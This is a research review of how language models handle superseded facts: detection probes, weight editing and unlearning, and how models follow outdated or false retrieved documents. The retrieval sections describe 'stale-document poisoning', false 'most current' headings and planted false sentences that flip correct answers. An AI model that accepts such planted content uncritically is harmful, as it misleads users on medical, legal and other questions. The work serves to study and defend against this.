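Most of the improvement came from the labels. Training a SAPLMA-style probe on changed and unchanged facts, instead of true and false statements, raised its score from 0.53 to 0.82. The other methods used no labeled examples of changed facts.

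Another probe separated stale recall from confabulation, with scores of 0.89 to 0.99. This could be useful because, unlike an invented answer, one that was once right gives a user something to check. However, the evidence is limited for some models. Qwen2.5 produced only 18 cases of stale recall in the study.

### What the probe may be detecting

A model cannot contain information about events after its training ended. Llama-2 has no record of a coach's dismissal in 2024, so the drift probe must be detecting something else that correlates with change.

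The probe might be detecting the kind of fact a question asks about. If coaches change more often than company owners, a probe that recognises questions about coaches will beat guessing. The year can also help, because for a model with data to 2022, the answer to a question about 2026 is more likely to have changed than the answer to one about 2023. The results fit the idea of the year helping. Scores were 0.93 to 0.95 for the three models with cutoffs in 2022 and 2023, and 0.83 to 0.85 for the three with cutoffs in June 2024, which had fewer later years to ask about. However, the later models also had fewer changed facts for a probe to learn from, which could produce the same pattern.

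The model may also have learned that a change was likely, for example because an election was due. The output of a probe that detected this would be a forecast based on what the model had learned by its cutoff.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe detects the state of the model's own knowledge. To support this, they chose facts that had changed between the cutoffs of two models and gave both models the same questions. The older model should have the old answer, while the newer model could have learned the new answer. In 12 pairs of models, the older model's score was higher 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. For Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, whose cutoffs are a year apart, the figure was 99.8% on 618 questions.

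Since the questions were identical, the researchers conclude that the difference must come from the models. But each model had its own probe, trained on that model's labels, and every question in the comparison was drifted for the older model and not for the newer one. Probes that had learned to reproduce their labels would give this result whatever clue they used. Some comparisons included about 985 questions, while a fifth of the dataset is only about 700. Unless the researchers wrote new questions for this test, the probes had already trained on some of them.

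A classifier trained with the same labels but only on the wording of the questions would show how much of the signal comes from the questions themselves. The comparison included no such classifier.

Another experiment gives a hint about what the activations represent. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations for stale and correct answers about heads of government, then removed this pattern from the models' activations or amplified it. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and fewer than 10% from three other models, so the models barely rely on it when they answer.

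Amplifying the pattern made the outdated name less likely and usually made the current holder's name more likely. But on questions models had answered correctly, it made the right name less likely and former holders' names more likely in three of the five models tested. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the pattern as competition between possible answers, which can be strong whether or not the leading answer is out of date. They calculated the pattern by a different method from the probe's weights, so the probe may be detecting something else.

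### Are confidence methods blind to change?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that any method based on correctness or uncertainty, not just entropy, "by construction" cannot detect drift, because the models represent drift separately from both.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosines between the drift probe's direction and those of the correctness and uncertainty probes were all between −0.14 and 0.14. Removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retraining the drift probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.001.

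These tests show that the drift probe doesn't just measure correctness or uncertainty. They are weaker evidence that the signals are fully independent. In a space with many dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. Llama-2 has 4,096 activations per layer, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 1 ÷ √4,096, or 0.016. Removing two directions out of 4,096 also leaves nearly all of the space intact, and in a control test, removing two random directions had a similarly small effect. Removing ten directions for each of the other signals still changed the drift score by less than 0.013.

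The drift and uncertainty scores were also slightly related, with a correlation that reached 0.20 in one model and was too large to be chance in most. A method that measures uncertainty would therefore get a little information about drift, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such methods are by construction unable to detect it.

The choice of questions may explain more of the result than the geometry does. The published counts imply that these small models answered only 8% to 24% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly. They nearly always got the changed facts wrong, so the test measured whether entropy could separate two groups of mostly wrong answers, and a score near 0.5 is unsurprising. In practice, people need to distinguish outdated answers from correct ones, and the average entropies of 1.99 and 1.12 suggest that uncertainty helps with that to some extent.

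A stronger model would answer far more of the unchanged questions correctly, which could change the comparison. Entropy might do better, because fewer of the unchanged answers would be uncertain, or worse, if stronger models state old facts with even more confidence. Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models. They also say that gradual shifts, such as changes in scientific consensus or norms, need different tests from facts with clear dates.

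In the experiments, an alarm based on the models' confidence missed about half of their outdated answers. This suggests that a confident answer is only weak evidence that a fact is still current.

Elbadry and colleagues also state that a system that uses the drift signal to decide when to search is about as accurate as one that searches when the model is uncertain, and retrieves less. They give no figures for this, so it is unclear how many searches the signal saves or how many outdated answers remain. The probe also needs access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers, and each new model needs its own labelled examples. If the probe mostly detects which kinds of fact change quickly, a simple rule based on the subject and the time since the cutoff might work nearly as well without that access.

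## Correcting the model's weights

Detecting a stale claim does not remove it from the model's weights. To change the weights, a developer can retrain the model from scratch, continue training it on newer text, fine-tune it (train it briefly on a small set of chosen examples), edit a few of its weights, or train it to forget the claim (unlearning).

The times per fact in this table come from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which timed fine-tuning and several editing methods on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

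| Method | What it changes | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every weight, starting from nothing | A full training run | The new data repeats old claims |
| Continued training | Usually every weight | Grows with the amount of new text | The model loses facts that the new text leaves out |
| Fine-tuning | Anything from one matrix to every weight | Under a second per fact | The new answer may not appear for reworded questions |
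| Knowledge editing | A few matrices | About 9 to 14 seconds per fact with MEMIT or AlphaEdit | The old answer disappears, and many edits can ruin the model |
| Unlearning | A small set of added weights, or every weight | Similar to fine-tuning | The claim survives in other wordings, and nothing replaces it |

Further training can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight small open models 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and then trained them on unrelated facts. The models became much worse at producing the invented answers. Their ability to judge whether a proposed answer was right declined more slowly, and it held up better in larger models and after longer training on the invented facts. A correction could fade in the same way if a developer later trains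 the model on something else.

### How ROME changes a fact

Many editing methods build on ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains these methods with the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The unedited model continues with "French", and the edit is supposed to change this to "English". Researchers often test edits with false claims like this one because the model cannot have learned them already.

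Meng and colleagues looked for where a model retrieves such facts by adding noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer answer correctly, then restoring the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the name, here "Darrieux", in certain early or middle layers did the most to recover the right answer.

In each of these layers, a matrix *W* multiplies a list of numbers *k*, the key, to produce another list *v*, the value, so *v = Wk*. The key identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model recalls about it. ROME searches for a new value *v∗* that makes the model answer "English". It then changes *W* to *W′*, so that the subject's key *k∗* produces this value:

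*W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)*

Here *v∗ − Wk∗* is the gap between ROME's target value and the value the matrix gives now. *C* is the average of *kkᵀ* over a large sample of keys from ordinary text, and *C⁻¹* is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula divides a column times a row, which is a matrix, by a row times a column, which is a single number. Every row of the resulting change is a multiple of the same row, which makes it a rank-one change.

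Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let *W* = [1 0; 0 1], *C* = [4 0; 0 1], *k∗* = (1, 1) and *v∗* = (3.5, 1), where semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

- The current value is *Wk∗* = (1, 1), so the gap is (2.5, 0).
- *C⁻¹* = [0.25 0; 0 1], so *C⁻¹k∗* = (0.25, 1).
- The divisor is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
- The column (2.5, 0) times the row (0.25, 1), divided by 1.25, gives a change of [0.5 2; 0 0].
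- The new matrix is *W′* = [1.5 2; 0 1], and *W′k∗* = (3.5, 1), as intended.

The edit also affects other subjects. A key of (1, 0) used to produce (1, 0) and now produces (1.5, 0). Without *C*, it would have produced (2.25, 0). *C* reduces the change for the kinds of key that are most common in ordinary text, but increases it for rare ones. For example, the output for (0, 1) goes from (0, 1) to (2, 1).

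MEMIT applies the same idea to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit also requires that the change have no effect on the outputs for a chosen set of keys. To protect (1, 0) in the example, it would use the matrix [1 2.5; 0 1], which still gives (3.5, 1) for *k∗* but leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. In a real model the protection is only approximate, because the software uses a limited sample of keys to determine what to protect. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting unintended changes build up over successive edits.

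### Success rates in realistic tests

Papers on editing used to report success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2 7B had answered wrongly, edited in the right answer to one question at a time, and asked again. The edited model was right only 38.5% of the time on average across six methods. A form of fine-tuning reached 61% and ROME 59%, while GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, reached 1%.

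Much of the difference came from the scoring. Earlier researchers had fed the model the correct words as it wrote, so that one mistake could not lead to another, and had cut off its answer at the length of the right one. In a test of ROME on Llama-3 8B, the success rate was 95% when the answer was cut to length and 48% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. One edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the right answer was "April 1st". Another gave the right name but kept repeating it, which would annoy users without misleading them.

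An edited model may also write the new answer in one context and contradict it in another. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, then added "not" to the prompts. On one widely used dataset, Llama-3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98% of the ordinary prompts and also to 69% of the negated ones, where that answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but the figure for negated prompts was only 6% on one of the other datasets. Unedited language models also often handle "not" badly.

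Their true-or-false test is stronger evidence. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, produced 93% of the new answers when completing sentences. It labeled only 37% of the same sentences true when they were presented with the new answers filled in.

### What many edits do to a model

Correcting a model from a list of overturned claims takes more than one edit. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell to 9.3%. The form of fine-tuning they tested still had a success rate of 40.5%, but ROME and MEMIT were at 0.2% or below.

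The damage can appear suddenly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 in rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's general ability held up for about ten rounds and then collapsed almost completely, so a test after 500 edits would have given no warning. Models that process images as well as text may be even more fragile. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the performance of every method had declined sharply by 50 edits.

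Some newer methods do better. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only a separate memory for short sequences of words, and the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains a model on stories that give the background to each new fact. Over five successive batches, the model lost only a little of what it had learned in earlier ones. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did not fall.

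Editing can also damage a model's ability to weigh the documents it finds in a search against what it already knows, and general exams can miss this. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B and then asked it about facts that the edits did not target. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one.

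| Version of the model | MMLU | Correct answers with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.8% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 2.9% |

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, left the model's MMLU score unchanged but made the model much worse at deciding which document to believe. Random weight changes of the same size as the edits had almost no such effect. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model scored close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Across two models, three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, although every edit passed the standard test for edits.

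Every question in Anand's test came with conflicting documents, so the loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a developer who edits a model that relies on search could fix a thousand answers and make many others worse. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also rose from 9.8 to 29.0 in the gentle LoRA version.

### Fine-tuning on all the corrections together

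Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has a poor reputation because editing researchers used it in an unusual way. Those researchers trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, and later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times. With 1,000 facts and Mistral 7B, switching to this order alone raised one method's success rate from 41% to 100%. Training on small batches instead of single facts then reduced the damage to general ability.

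The resulting method, LocFT-BF, usually changes a single matrix. These are the results for 3,000 facts in Llama-3 8B, whose average score on five general tasks was 57.3 before the update:

| Method | Updated facts correct | Reworded questions correct | General score | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.27 |

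At that speed, the whole update takes about 14 minutes. The researchers also installed 100,000 facts in Qwen2.5 72B. The model answered 99.8% of the original questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because it could revisit every fact, while the editing methods took them in sequence. But a developer with a file of supersession records also has all the facts available, and can fine-tune the original weights on the whole file whenever it grows.

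LocFT-BF's main weakness is with reworded prompts. On one dataset, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 11.8% of prompts that put irrelevant text before the question. Training on several wordings of each fact improved such results. The general tests also contained no conflicting documents, so they would not have detected the damage that Anand measured. It is unclear whether LocFT-BF does the same harm, because Anand tested LoRA edits applied one at a time.

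### Overwriting facts that used to be true

Overwriting suits errors, such as the one-year period in the French directive, but when a fact has changed, the old answer is still correct for questions about the past. Yin and colleagues built the ATOKE benchmark to measure how well edited models retain these old answers. It contains 8,820 series of dated facts, such as a country's successive leaders. After a ROME edit, GPT-J correctly answered 99.99% of the dated questions about the new fact but only 2.41% of those about the old one. After several updates to the same fact, it correctly answered only 0.26% of the historical questions.

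The remedy, METO, edits both the old and the new fact into the model, with their dates. It also trains the model to supply the dates, for example by continuing "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". With ROME, this raised the score on old facts to 20.25% and barely changed the score on new ones. With MEMIT, the score on old facts rose from 2.22% to 30.31%, but the score on new ones fell from 99.66% to 86.40%.

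In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these low scores. They took 500 dated facts that Llama-3 8B already answered correctly and repeated the noise experiment, adding noise to either the subject's name or the date. Restoring the activations at the end of the name helped a great deal when the noise was in the name, but hardly at all when it was in the date. The model appears to combine the name and date later, when it writes its answer.

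The key for a subject is therefore almost the same whatever the year at the place where ROME and its successors edit the model. In the two-number example, suppose a question about 2026 produces the key (1, 1), and the same question about 2023 produces (1, 0.9). The edited matrix turns the first into (3.5, 1) and the second into (3.3, 0.9), so the model gets nearly the same value for both years.

This difficulty is real but depends on the model, so Huang and colleagues go too far in calling it a geometric limit that no training objective can overcome. They report a cosine of at least 0.97 between the model's internal states for the two dates, but two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length. In their own tests, they used AlphaEdit to install the old and new answers as two separate edits. GPT-J then gave both answers correctly for 95.3% of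 real changes, while Llama-3 did so for only 19.4%.

### One value for several dates

PRISM Edit looks for a single value that works with every date, and leaves it to the later layers to pick out the right answer. It starts from the model's existing value *v₀* and adds an adjustment *δ*, so that *v∗ = v₀ + δ*. It chooses *δ* to minimise:

*loss(new date) + 2 × loss(old date) + 2 × loss(no date) + Ω(δ)*

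Each loss is *−ln P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives to the right answer for that prompt. *Ω(δ)* penalises large adjustments and side effects. If the question is who is mayor of Toronto, the old-date prompt should produce John Tory, who left office in February 2023. The other two should produce Olivia Chow, who succeeded him that July. If *P* is 0.9 for the new date, 0.5 for the old date and 0.8 without a date, the first three terms are 0.11, 1.39 and 0.45. The old-date term makes up most of the total, so the next adjustment will mainly improve that answer.

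To test the method, the researchers built TimeConflict, a set of 22,708 changes taken from Wikidata. It covers 24 kinds of relationship, though employers, positions and sports teams make up 72% of it. They tested 1,000 real changes, the same changes with made-up successors, and 1,000 invented changes adapted from CounterFact, an older dataset. These are the results for Llama-3 8B:

| Dataset | New date | Old date | No date | Both dates correct | Best other method, both dates |
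|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted CounterFact | 86.4% | 95.5% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| TimeConflict, real successors | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 37.4% | 19.4% |
| TimeConflict, made-up successors | 36.0% | 60.2% | 37.4% | 22.8% | 6.5% |

Averaged over the three datasets, PRISM Edit beat the best competing method by 23.3 points at getting both dates right and by 33.7 points at answering undated questions. For real changes, though, the model still got at least one of the two dates wrong in more than 60% of cases.

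PRISM Edit does better on undated questions because, unlike the competing methods, it trains on an undated prompt. In a smaller test on 100 records, leaving that prompt out of the loss lowered the score on undated questions from 74% to 39%. Other editing methods could probably benefit from including such prompts too.

Another experiment supports the idea that later processing selects the answer. When the researchers stopped the final token from drawing on the date words in layers 2 to 8, the share of facts with both dates correct fell from 74% to 23%, while the undated score stayed at 76%.

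The main experiments used years rather than TimeConflict's exact days, and every fact had only one old and one new answer. A fact with five successive answers might be much harder. GRACE did far better than PRISM Edit on TimeConflict when the question matched the stored wording, answering correctly for both dates in 93.5% of real changes. But on reworded questions about the new fact, GRACE scored 7.5%, the same as the unedited model, while PRISM Edit scored 48.1%.

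### Models that confirm both answers

A model trained to produce a new answer may still label the old one as correct. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues first taught their eight models the invented facts, then replaced the answer in every training sentence and trained them further. The models gave the new answer when they had to supply one, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they tended to answer yes for both the old and the new.

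People often put what they already believe into a question. A model that names the new drug when asked for the cure could still wrongly say yes when a user asks, "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" A test that only asks the model to name the cure will miss this error.

The models' training text didn't state that the old answer had become wrong. Real updates often leave this out too, since a report about a new chief executive may not mention the old one. Developers could also train on sentences from a supersession record that give the old answer and the date it stopped being correct.

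Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard Hot 100 song chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This may be ordinary confusion between neighbouring weeks. A model relying on superseded answers should make the mistake more often with songs from the earlier week, but Gemini 3 Flash made it about equally in both directions. GPT 5.4 did make it more often with songs from earlier weeks.

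### Removing a claim without replacing it

When a journal retracts a paper, there may be no new answer to replace the old one. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make models forget 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained the models to forget the answers to one set, and tested them on both. If the models had lost the claims themselves, they should have failed both sets.

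A method called gradient difference minimises:

*ln P(claimed answer) + λ × (−ln P(right answer to other questions))*

The first term pushes down the probability of the claim, the second protects other knowledge, and *λ* sets the balance. Negative preference optimisation also lowers the probability of the claimed answers, but limits how hard it pushes once they have become unlikely. The researchers combined it with the same kind of protection. This table shows how often the models still gave the claimed answer:

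| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| OLMo 7B, gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3 8B, gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3 8B, negative preference optimisation | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

Gradient difference mostly taught the models to avoid the claim on the questions they had trained on, but the effect partly spread to questions they had not trained on. When OLMo trained on the other set instead, its exact matches on the untrained questions fell from 87.9% to 54.9%, although a looser measure of matching wording fell only from 94.7% to 82.5%.

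Negative preference optimisation did remove the claims in both sets from Llama-3, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 14 points. The model's score on sound research, measured with claims from papers that the retracted ones had cited, fell from 83.7% to 66.2%.

Making a model forget a retracted claim would be a poor way to handle most retractions, even if it could be done cleanly. Someone who asks about a retracted paper needs to know that the journal withdrew it and why, and a model that has forgotten the claim is less able to explain this.

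### When to change the weights

Changing the weights makes most sense for a claim that was never true, has one clear replacement and does harm when a model repeats it. A wrong drug dose that was later corrected, or a misprinted option number in an internet standard, would qualify. The case is stronger if the model has to work offline, for example on a device in an ambulance, because retrieval cannot supply the correction there.

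Correcting the weights makes less sense for facts that keep changing, such as office holders and prices. Each change requires another update, which must not erase the old answer. Retrieval can usually provide the current answer without changing the weights. Updating a fact in the weights also does not guarantee that the model will correct the conclusions it draws from that fact.

On present evidence, the best approach is to collect the corrections and fine-tune the original weights on all of them together. For a fact that has changed, the training examples should include several wordings, the old answer with an old date, the new answer with and without a date, and a statement that the old answer is no longer correct. The developer should then ask the updated model to confirm or reject each answer, and test its general ability. If the product uses search, the developer should also check how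 well the model chooses between conflicting documents on unrelated subjects.

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none updated a leading commercial model. The companies that own leading commercial models can run these tests, but most of their customers cannot change the weights.

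## How models treat an outdated document

Companies that cannot change a model's weights can supply it with documents instead, but this helps only if the documents are current. Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of outdated documents using their collection of 317 overturned claims. They asked models each question without a document, then with a single line of outdated advice that had once been official.

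OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document. Once the input contained the outdated line, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

### How often one document flips a correct answer

The measure counts only questions that a model first answered correctly:

*flip rate = correct answers that became wrong ÷ correct answers without a document*

The flip rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when it is given an outdated document, so it leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway. Llama 3.1 8B answered 53 medical questions correctly on its own. When the researchers added a line that began "Retrieved documentation from", followed by a year and the old advice, 16 of those answers became wrong, a flip rate of 30%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 19 of 51, or 37%. Telling the models to follow the documentation when it conflicted with their prior knowledge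 raised the rates to 66% and 75%, respectively. The researchers call this "stale-document poisoning", although it can happen without an attacker.

The next table gives the flip rates by subject. The four open models were told to follow the document. The paper does not make clear whether GPT-5.5 was too.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
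| Qwen2.5 72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

Larger models were not reliably safer. In medicine the two large open models did worse than their small counterparts, and in software they did better. GPT-5.5's samples outside medicine are too small for a firm comparison.

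The models accepted current documents just as readily. When the line contained the current advice, Llama 70B answered all 87 medical questions correctly, up from 64 without a document. Across six models, the current line corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers without making any right answers wrong. This comparison covered only medicine, but it shows why developers can't simply train models to ignore documents. Models need them most for recent changes. Without a document, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 were right every time on 33 medical reversals that predate the models by years, but on recent reversals GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87%.

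An irrelevant line of text might also flip some answers, and the study did not measure how many. But the old advice probably caused most of the flips. In one count, 32 of Llama 8B's 35 wrong answers repeated that advice, as did 33 of Qwen 7B's 36.

### Instructions to trust the document

Some of the prompts also introduced the old advice as the "most current" documentation, which was false. To separate the effect of this heading from that of the instruction, Ahmed and colleagues tested all four combinations on the medical questions:

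| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading and instruction to follow | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading and instruction to follow | 76% | 66% |

The false heading misled Qwen when it appeared alone, but had almost no further effect once the prompt contained the instruction. Under the neutral heading, the instruction produced 19 more wrong answers from each model and corrected none. The instruction mattered less in some other subjects, such as law, where Llama 8B's flip rate rose only from 17% to 20%.

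Developers have a good reason to write such instructions, since a model that sticks to its documents is less likely to make things up. The opposite instruction also works. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 100 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each with one false sentence. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 8% of the time. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed it 51% and 71% of the time.

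Having a model trust its own knowledge would be a poor general remedy for outdated documents, because the model will also reject documents that would have corrected its stale claims. That test could not measure this drawback, since every sentence in it was false. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly finds, across a wider set of tasks, that the same document can help or harm, depending on whether the task requires the document or the model's own knowledge.

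Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a method that favours neither the document nor the model's own knowledge in advance. The model writes out the document's answer and its own answer separately, identifies where they conflict, and then decides. On questions where the researchers had swapped a name in the document, the model answered 88.0% correctly with this method and 79.3% with a prompt that only warned of possible conflicts. A wrong name is easier to isolate than outdated advice, so the gain may not carry over to outdated documents.

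### Earlier research on memory and documents

Researchers had studied conflicts between a model's memory and its documents for years before anyone focused on outdated documents, and their results seemed contradictory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed names in passages that a model had already used to answer correctly. In one passage, they replaced Germany with Taiwan as the country on which the United States declared war in 1917, but the model still answered Germany. A model trained on news questions gave the memorised answer up to 75% of the time.

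The passages may have been the problem, because swapping a name leaves the rest of the text describing the original. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write coherent false passages instead. When all the evidence contradicted GPT-4's memory, it kept its own answer in only 9% of the cases where it chose a side. When one passage supported its memory and one contradicted it, it kept its answer 65% of the time.

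The second result is a problem when knowledge has been overturned. If a model has learned the old answer and a search returns one outdated page and one current page, the model may follow the outdated page because it agrees with what the model learned.

Models have since become even more willing to follow a single document. In Jeripity Venkata's main experiment, with 450 questions, GPT-5.5 followed a single false sentence 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99%. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 84% and 85%. They resisted the false sentence most often on well-known facts, so they would probably be easier to mislead about an obscure regulation than about the name of a president.

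*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that models reject some errors because they are implausible. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o accepted a document that gave 45 mg instead of the correct 30 mg, but rejected one that gave 300 mg. Outdated advice would usually pass this kind of check, since experts once endorsed it.

Deferring to documents is still a sensible default. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) used question sets in which the document contains the accepted answer. On one set of news questions, Llama 2 7B's unaided answer conflicted with the document 82% of the time, so a model that kept its own answer would usually have been wrong.

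### Old and new documents together

The one-line documents in the poisoning study are artificial. A real page has explanations and other clues to its age, and a search usually returns several pages, some of them current. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic conditions in *HoH*. They drew 10,000 questions from changes between monthly versions of Wikipedia. In their prompts, they gave the model the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told it to prefer the most current information.

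Given one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4%. Adding one outdated passage changed these figures to 81% and 15%. Both inputs contained the correct answer and the dates needed to choose it.

The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Llama 70B was right 88% of the time with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time with the newest first and 62% with the oldest first. A developer who sorts results by date should test both orders on the model in use.

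The same thing can happen with an assistant's stored notes. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) lists cases in which models switched from the latest entry in memory to an obsolete one. In one case, Qwen2.5 changed its answer from Taipei, which was current, to Jerusalem, which was outdated. These cases were picked for inspection, so they don't show how often models make this switch.

Software can also try to remove outdated documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, gave equal weight to a document's relevance and its recency, plus a small bonus for wording about one version replacing another. This is how often the models failed to give the current answer when the dates were correct:

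| Subject and model | Ordinary search | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

Re-ranking lowered the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points but still left more than half the answers wrong. The failure rates cover all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the models could not answer alone, so they are not comparable with the flip rates. The re-ranker made little difference without dates. When the dates were incorrect, it never selected the current document, which was worse than not re-ranking.

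### The same document on two dates

A flipped answer does not show whether a model can judge if a document still applies, because the current and outdated lines differ in content as well as status. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 changes with clear end dates and, for each one, put the same document in two prompts that differed only in their as-of date, one before the change and one after it. The model chose between the old answer and the new one.

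For example, a model could be given a document that describes the *Chevron* rule and asked whether a judge should defer to an agency. The right answer would be yes if the year were 2010 and no if it were 2026.

The score compares how often the model gives the old answer on the two dates:

*gap = share of old answers while the rule applies − share of old answers afterwards*

A perfect score is 1, and a model that always follows the document or always ignores it scores 0. The researchers tested prompts with only dates, prompts with a sentence stating when the advice stopped applying, and prompts with that end date in a small table.

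| Model | Dates alone | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen 72B switched correctly for 6 of the 50 changes and Llama 70B for 7. With a stated end date, Qwen 72B switched correctly for all 50 in both the sentence and table formats, while Llama 70B did so for 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

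The researchers conclude that models have the dates but fail to use them properly, which is only partly fair. A model cannot tell from a 2010 document and a 2026 question that a rule ended in 2024, so it has to recall that. It may never have learned about the change, or it may have learned about it and failed to apply it. Asking each model beforehand when the rule ended would have distinguished between these explanations.

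The test was also easier than ordinary use because the model had only two answers to choose from and the prompt included an instruction to judge whether the document still applied, which a user would rarely think to add.

Next, the researchers looked inside the two large models to see how the as-of date affects the answer. They ran both prompts and copied the activations at the position of the as-of date from one run into the other. This transferred nearly all of the preference for the old or new answer. Copying the activations at the document's own date had almost no effect.

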